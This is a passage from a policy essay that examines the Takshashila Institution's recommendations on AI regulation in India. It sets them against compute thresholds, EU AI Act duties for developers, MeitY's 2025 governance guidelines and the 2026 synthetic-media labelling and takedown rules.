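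The Pathway touches on such dangers in a passage headed "The Real Risks of General Purpose AI Models". It notes that executives from Microsoft and OpenAI had called for licensing of the most powerful AI tools, and that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Takshashila team sides with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who replied that the letter exaggerated hypothetical risks and that the real ones were overreliance on inaccurate tools, the concentration of power in a few companies, and near-term security risks.

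This reply sets priorities but does not answer the objection, because rules about uses are especially likely to miss the security risks that the team itself considers real.

The later papers go a little further. Goswami's paper for the Takshashila Institution lists loss of control over advanced AI among the existential risks. It recommends shared resources for safety research but does not propose any duties for developers of such systems.

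Reddy and colleagues doubted that governments could use the amount of computation spent on training to identify the models that need extra rules. The EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the United States had used 10^26. Reddy and colleagues predicted that such thresholds would become irrelevant, because smaller models were becoming more efficient and developers were using more computation after training, when a model answers questions. Goswami and colleagues later judged the prediction partly accurate. The United States had dropped the disclosure rules tied to its threshold, but the EU had kept its threshold alongside other criteria, such as tests of what a model can do.

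Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, comes closest to an answer. He compares regulation to a brake that works too late, because harms take time to surface and lobbying weakens the rules. Capable models also spread to thousands of companies, which makes it harder to know whom to regulate. Reddy thinks a dramatic event can shorten the delay. His example is Anthropic's model Mythos, which could exploit software vulnerabilities autonomously and prompted governments to consider oversight before deployment. He also wants governments to build up their capacity to monitor AI, but does not say whether they should be able to refuse a release.

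Mythos shows that the objection is sound. That model was dangerous because of what it could do, and someone has to test for such abilities before release, whatever product the developer has in mind. The first advisory would not have ensured such testing either. It required permission for "under-testing / unreliable" models, so the developer of a thoroughly tested model that could reliably break into computers could have argued that it didn't need permission.

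A government can also impose duties on model developers without a general permit system. Under the EU's AI Act, as Reddy and colleagues describe it, developers of the models with the greatest potential impact must assess and reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose AI must tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. With that information, the maker of the triage tool would know much more about the model it was adapting. Takshashila's scholars describe these duties but do not recommend them for India.

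### India's guidelines and labelling rules

The government's approach has since moved closer to Takshashila's. MeitY released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework*. The guidelines set out seven guiding principles, and Business Standard's *Governing AI* (2025) called the guidelines a pragmatic step while India has no dedicated AI law. Goswami and colleagues describe a system in which companies largely regulate themselves, while existing regulators in fields such as finance and health handle high-risk uses. This is close to what the Pathway recommends for applications.

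The guidelines go further than the Pathway on institutions, providing for an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy and an AI Safety Institute to work on testing and standards. The institute could in principle examine models themselves, which would help close the gap in rules about uses. But Goswami and colleagues point out that the system relies on voluntary adoption and has no dedicated funding for enforcement. In April 2026 MeitY announced an AI Governance and Economic Group chaired by Vaishnaw. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* calls it India's first formal, top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries.

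The labelling rules of February 2026 fit Takshashila's approach less well. They are binding, and their basic duty applies to media because it is synthetic, whereas risk-based regulation would start from the harm a particular use could do. People who see labels everywhere may also stop noticing them, a side effect that Reddy and Naik described.

Platforms also have only three hours to disable access to synthetic content deemed unlawful. The Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate warn of greater potential for censorship in a report covered by Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance*. The worry is reasonable because a platform that could lose its safe harbour has little time to check whether the content is unlawful, and it risks much less by removing lawful satire than by leaving up an unlawful fake.

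There is no evidence that Takshashila influenced either the guidelines or the labelling rules. NIST and the EU had proposed risk-based schemes before the Pathway appeared, and MeitY had already asked for labels in its March 2024 advisories.
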